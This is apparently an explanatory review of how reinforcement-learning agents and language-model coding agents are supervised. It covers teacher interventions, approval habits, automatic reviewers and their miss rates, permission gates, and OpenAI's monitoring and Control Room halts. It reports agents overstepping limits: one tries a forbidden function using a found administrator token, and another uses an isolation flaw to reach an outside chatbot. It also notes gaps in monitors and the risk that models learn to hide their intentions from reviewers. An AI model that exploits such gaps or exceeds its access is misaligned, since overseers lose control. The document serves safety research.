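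Any intervention that meets the two conditions is safe, but some teach better than others. The teacher learns which to use, in what order and when to switch. It switches once the agent's reward is high enough and its need for rescue is low enough. The teacher finds good settings by training successive groups of agents, measuring each group's final performance and adjusting the settings for the next group.

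Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, a board of 100 squares with holes to avoid, where the agent slips sideways on one move in five. One teacher moved the agent back one step. Its agents learned to reach the goal but came to rely on being moved back, and they succeeded in 83 to 85 percent of attempts without the teacher. A stricter teacher sent its agents back to the start, and they never learned to reach the goal. The learned sequence began with the gentle reset and then switched to the strict one. Its agents succeeded in 96 percent of attempts without the teacher, compared with 77 percent for agents trained without one. None of the supervised agents fell into a hole during training, while each unsupervised agent fell in about 3,000 times.

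In the other task, the agent landed a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that the agent couldn't see. The trigger was a funnel above the pad. A narrow funnel kept the craft almost directly over the pad, while a wide one let it approach from the side.

| Teacher | Average failures in training | Failure rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 30.0% |
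| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide (learned sequence) | 1.6 | 10.5% |

The narrow funnel was the safest during training but produced the most dangerous agents, because they had never entered large parts of the space around the pad and hadn't learned how to act there. In a repeat of the experiment, they crashed in 23.4 percent of attempts, still the worst result. The learned sequence avoided nearly all the training failures and produced agents almost as good as those trained without a teacher, though they failed about one time in ten.

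The teacher needs to practise on many agents to find the sequence. It trained 30 for the frozen lake and ten for each set of settings in the landing task. However, the sequence also worked for agents with noisy sensors or a smaller network. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that engineers could find a sequence in simulation and then use it with physical machines, but these experiments did not test that.

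### Loosening the trigger

Another way to withdraw the teacher is to make it more tolerant over time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. Their teacher was a driving program trained on a simpler road, so it wasn't an expert on the new one. At each step, the car receives a safety cost for driving too close to another vehicle:

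$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{1.2\,v}\right)$$

where d is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, any gap of 24 m or more costs nothing, and a gap of 18 m costs 0.25. If the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives from the next step until the end of the attempt.

After each round of training, the program adjusts the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + 0.5\,(r^{*} - \hat r)$$

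where r̂ is the recent intervention rate and r* is a reference rate. The threshold can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum. Suppose r* is 5 percent, the best of the four values that Huang and colleagues tried. If the teacher has recently been in control 1 percent of the time, τ rises by 0.02. If it has been in control 25 percent of the time, τ falls by 0.1 and the teacher becomes stricter.

In the simulator, cars trained this way crashed in 1 to 2 percent of test drives, depending on how heavy the traffic was, compared with 1 to 4 percent for cars trained with EGPO. When the researchers replaced the changing threshold with a fixed form of intervention, the crash rate rose to 6 to 9 percent. With the changing threshold, the trained car also drove faster than its teacher and kept safer gaps, and the two crashed equally often in medium traffic.

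In traffic replayed from recordings of a real US motorway, the car crashed in 9 percent of drives, compared with 1 percent in the simulator. EGPO crashed in 11 percent of drives in the same traffic. Some of the increase may come from the test itself, because the recorded vehicles followed their original paths and couldn't brake for the car. But 9 percent is far too high for a real road, and the simulator result was a poor predictor of it.

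### Why a falling intervention rate can mislead

With this changing threshold, a car's intervention rate can fall without the car driving any better. Suppose it keeps following other vehicles at a distance of 18 m while travelling at 20 m/s. With τ at 0.2, the teacher takes over. After five rounds at an intervention rate of 1 percent, τ is 0.3 and the teacher no longer takes over at that distance. The rate then falls further, which raises τ again. If τ were allowed to reach 1, the teacher would eventually stop intervening altogether, because the cost can't exceed 1.

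The takeover rate also depends on what the agent encounters. On the Tianjin campus, takeovers had become less frequent by 40,000 steps, but a jump at 50,000 showed that the vehicle still couldn't handle traffic. If the researchers had stopped at 40,000 steps, the vehicle would have looked ready. A danger that occurs once in a year of driving would hardly affect the rate in a 2.8-hour trial.

A third possibility is that the teacher has become worse at noticing danger. A supervisor who is tired or bored from watching a nearly competent car may intervene less because they miss more, and the record would look the same as if the car had improved. The intervention rate also depends on whose interventions the researchers count. For UniIntervene++, it was 0.8 percent without the automatic teachers and 56 percent with them.

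Under the limit from CISR, a low rate is meaningful only if the policy and the trigger stay fixed, the teacher responds every time, and the agent later works in the same conditions. A rate that researchers measure while the agent is learning, the trigger is loosening or the supervisor is getting tired meets few of these requirements.

### Keeping the teacher or withdrawing it

The best reason to keep a teacher is that the agent and its surroundings may change. The Pong experiments showed that an agent that keeps learning can forget a danger it has long avoided. Even an agent that has stopped learning may meet new conditions, as the simulated cars did in recorded traffic. An automatic check that works reliably and takes few resources to run may as well stay. Turchetta and colleagues assume that their interventions end with training, but note that engineers would probably build a safety controller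 into the agent if it were practical to use after training.

A teacher can't always keep supervising the agent. A motion-capture system that prevents collisions in a laboratory is no use to a robot in someone's kitchen. Assigning a person to every robot would cancel out much of the saving from automation, and a person who almost never has to act is a poor safeguard. A company that keeps such a supervisor may also overestimate its protection.

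Too much help can also make the agent worse. The agents in the narrow funnel never learned to deal with the situations their teacher kept them out of. *UniIntervene++* addresses this by regularly letting the robot act alone for a short stretch. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The stretches get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a safety failure. On one task, in which the robot had to move a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent, and its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 percent. These solo tests are a better basis for withdrawing supervision than the intervention rate, because they measure what the robot does without help.

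It therefore makes sense to withdraw human control in steps, as tests of the agent acting alone justify each step, and to keep automatic protection against the worst outcomes. A robot that folds towels can work without a supervisor even if it fails one time in ten, since someone can refold the towel, but a car that fails that often can't, because a failure could injure or kill someone.

### Testing the agent alone

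A fair test of whether supervision can be withdrawn starts by freezing the policy, so that the tested agent is the one people will use. Testers then switch off all help that won't be available later, including automatic teachers. If a safety controller will stay in place, it should stay on during the test. Researchers increasingly run such tests for robot arms. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a study of five real manipulation tasks, separately evaluates final policies without human intervention.

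The test should measure both harm and success. In the driving simulator, Li and colleagues also trained a car purely to imitate recorded human driving. It had 0.12 collisions per drive, fewer than the human driver's 0.39, but it never reached its destination. Near misses are also worth recording because they are more common than accidents. The penalty for short gaps used by Huang and colleagues is one way to record them.

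Testers should include conditions the agent hasn't trained in, such as new roads, heavier traffic and failing sensors, and report the results for each separately. An average over both kinds of traffic would have hidden the jump from 1 or 2 percent to 9 percent. Testers should also stage rare dangers, which might not otherwise occur during the test. Running the same policy with and without its teacher would show how much it still depends on help.

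The amount of testing matters too. If a car drives without supervision for 2.8 hours and has no accidents, its true accident rate could still be as high as about one per hour, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it has fewer than one accident per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of driving without an accident.

Testing a dangerous agent without its teacher can cause an accident. Turchetta and colleagues propose evaluating unfinished agents under an intervention that keeps them safe. Testers could do the same with a finished agent and count every rescue as a failure. If the trigger states surround the danger and the teacher always responds, nobody gets hurt, and the rescue rate is an upper limit on how often the agent would fail alone. The true rate may be lower, because the agent might have recovered from some of those situations by itself. Testers could then remove the teacher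 for a smaller trial at low speed or with dummies in place of people.

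## How are the actions of language-model agents overseen?

Many current agents are language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further by reinforcement learning. A developer might ask such a model to fix a bug in a program and reward it if the repaired program passes its tests. The model's actions are text that other software carries out, such as commands to a computer, changes to files and requests to websites. The state includes everything on the computer, but the agent sees only the part it has looked at.

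The oversight loop is the same as in the lava world, except that the agent's action is a command instead of a move. The teacher can be the user, a list of rules or a second language model, which developers usually call a reviewer.

### From proposal to safer alternative

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`. This command runs the instructions listed under "migrate" in the project's Makefile. In this project, those instructions update the database but also delete three of its tables.

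Their system, Caper, saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the proposed command there and gives a reviewer a short report of what changed. It keeps the result if the reviewer approves and restores the saved state if not. The session went like this:

1. The agent proposed to read the Makefile, and the reviewer approved.
2. The agent proposed `make migrate`. In the trial run, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer refused because data would be lost and there was no backup.
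3. The agent read the migration script, made a backup of the database and ran the script by itself. The reviewer approved each step, and the update went through with all tables intact.

This refusal came with a reason, which the penalty in the lava world did not, so the agent could change its plan immediately without any change to the model. A reviewer that saw only the request and the commands approved `make migrate`, which deleted the tables.

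### A person who approves every action

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But when the agent showed the same users a whole plan before starting work, they rejected it 39 percent of the time.

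An experiment gives better evidence that people approve requests by habit. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped 89 percent of them. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, much as drivers lose attention during long monitoring.

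The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all of those. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. However, users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

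### Fixed permission rules

A permission rule allows or forbids every command that matches a pattern. Applying the rule takes very little computation and gives the same result each time. Claude Code lets its agent read and search files under such rules without asking for approval. Anthropic also has a category of absolute rules, called "hard denies", for actions such as sending secrets to an outside server. The automatic reviewer is meant never to approve these actions, even if the user asks.

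People tend to write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without further approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules while automatic review is on.

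A rule protects the computer only if software enforces it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written instructions with a gate enforced by software for four coding agents. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried a forbidden function with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times.

Permission rules are much weaker than shields because they only compare text and don't calculate where an action could lead. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, so no rule based only on the command's text can be right for both.

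### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, handles the actions that simple rules can't settle. By November 12, 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. A language model reviews everything else. It first answers only yes or no, and tends to block. If its first answer is to block, it reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

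Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| Error | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unwanted actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check prevents hundreds of needless refusals per 10,000 actions, but it lets through more than twice as many of the dangerous ones. The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant but also the least certain, because with only 52 examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

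In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it recognised the danger but mistakenly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, the reviewer might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher error rates. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services or deleting files and branches. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task. The three tools' reviewers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent of the actions outside these limits, respectively, and stopped 37, 10 and 31 percent of the permitted ones.

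Some of the rules were deliberately left out of the requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets, but didn't say to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

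| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: rules stated | Permitted actions stopped: original request | Permitted actions stopped: rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests rose from 54 to 67 percent just because the reviewer judged the same 24 actions again, so small differences in the table mean little. Stating the rules had a far larger effect. None of the agents proposed a forbidden action when they repeated all the tasks this way. Telling the agent exactly what it may touch therefore seems to help more than improving the reviewer. But the researchers took their rules from the answer key, and in practice users would have to come up with their own.

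A stronger model reduced misses only for Claude Code, and only because it declined to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second check. The software treats a missing answer as a decision to block the action, so the number of permitted actions it blocked in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Deciding what the reviewer should see is harder. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also hides the results of earlier commands, because they might include instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. But the reviewer may need an earlier result to tell whose job a command would cancel, since the command may contain only the job's number. In tests with a common procedure and the rules stated, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers missed 60 percent of forbidden cancellations without these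 results and 4 percent with them.

### What is harder than in robotics

Projection can correct a robot arm's unsafe action by replacing it with the nearest safe one, but it doesn't work for commands, which have no useful measure of distance. `rm -r build` and `rm -r src` differ by one word, but the first may delete temporary files and the second the source code. Masking the dangerous commands in advance doesn't work either, because nobody can list all possible commands. The reviewer therefore usually rejects a dangerous command and leaves the agent to find an alternative.

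There is also no complete model of the environment. The effect of a command depends on every program it starts and every file those programs read, whereas a car's braking distance can be calculated from a formula. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters with 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly destroyed a file. Each task was paired with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

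| What the reviewer had, besides the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A language model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With the prediction, the reviewer prevented slightly more harm, but it was so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless commands. In a separate comparison inside Claude Code, trial runs reduced harm from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the 62.7 percent figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

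A language-model agent's action can be tried in a workspace that is then restored, whereas a car crash can't be undone. This works only if the action's effects stay inside the workspace. A password can't be recalled once the agent has sent it out, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network during trials. A trial may also miss harm if a tool behaves differently the second time or if its harmful effects are delayed.

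Delayed harm is a problem for any reviewer that checks one action at a time. An agent can write a faulty line of code today that does damage only when someone runs the program next month. Saunders and colleagues' overseers could wait to intervene until the Pong paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone, but when harm is delayed there may be no such moment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model working for long periods sometimes combined steps that looked acceptable into an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session so that the user can decide whether to continue.

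### Review during training

Refusing an agent's command during ordinary use affects only the current session. A developer can also attach a penalty to the refusal during training, which makes the agent less likely to issue similar commands in every later session. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the company improves the reward models that score the agent's work so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour.

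As with the penalties for other agents, this may teach the model to avoid refusals without avoiding the harm. If the reviewer reads the model's written reasoning, the model could also learn to leave its intentions out of it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make this less likely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

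People can't approve each action in training because there are far too many. OpenAI instead uses several layers of automatic monitoring, outlined in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Suspicious cases go to a reviewing model, then to investigating agents and finally to people. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

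OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The agent could therefore keep acting for an hour after the detection. This kind of monitoring mostly detects actions after they have happened, whereas a reviewer in Claude Code holds back each command until it has decided whether to allow it.

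### Stopping a whole job

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company does when monitoring finds a problem. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI by default requires those working with Codex to use a reviewer that checks risky actions.

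For research, OpenAI built a central system that can stop an entire job, such as a training run or a test with many agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how:

1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
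2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software refuses the request, so the agents in the job can't produce any further actions.

The halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of rechecking each one. In that time, an agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more. The halt also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, and cutting off the model's output doesn't by itself end a program that the agent has started.

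A reviewer that checks single actions can refuse one command and let the rest of the work continue. Stopping the whole job is a poor response to a single bad command because it also ends the harmless work and gives the agents no safer alternative. It makes more sense when the danger comes from a series of actions, or when nobody knows which of many agents to trust. Stopping the job also doesn't require the researcher who wrote it to have included a way to stop it.

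If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This default is reasonable because a training job can usually wait.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.
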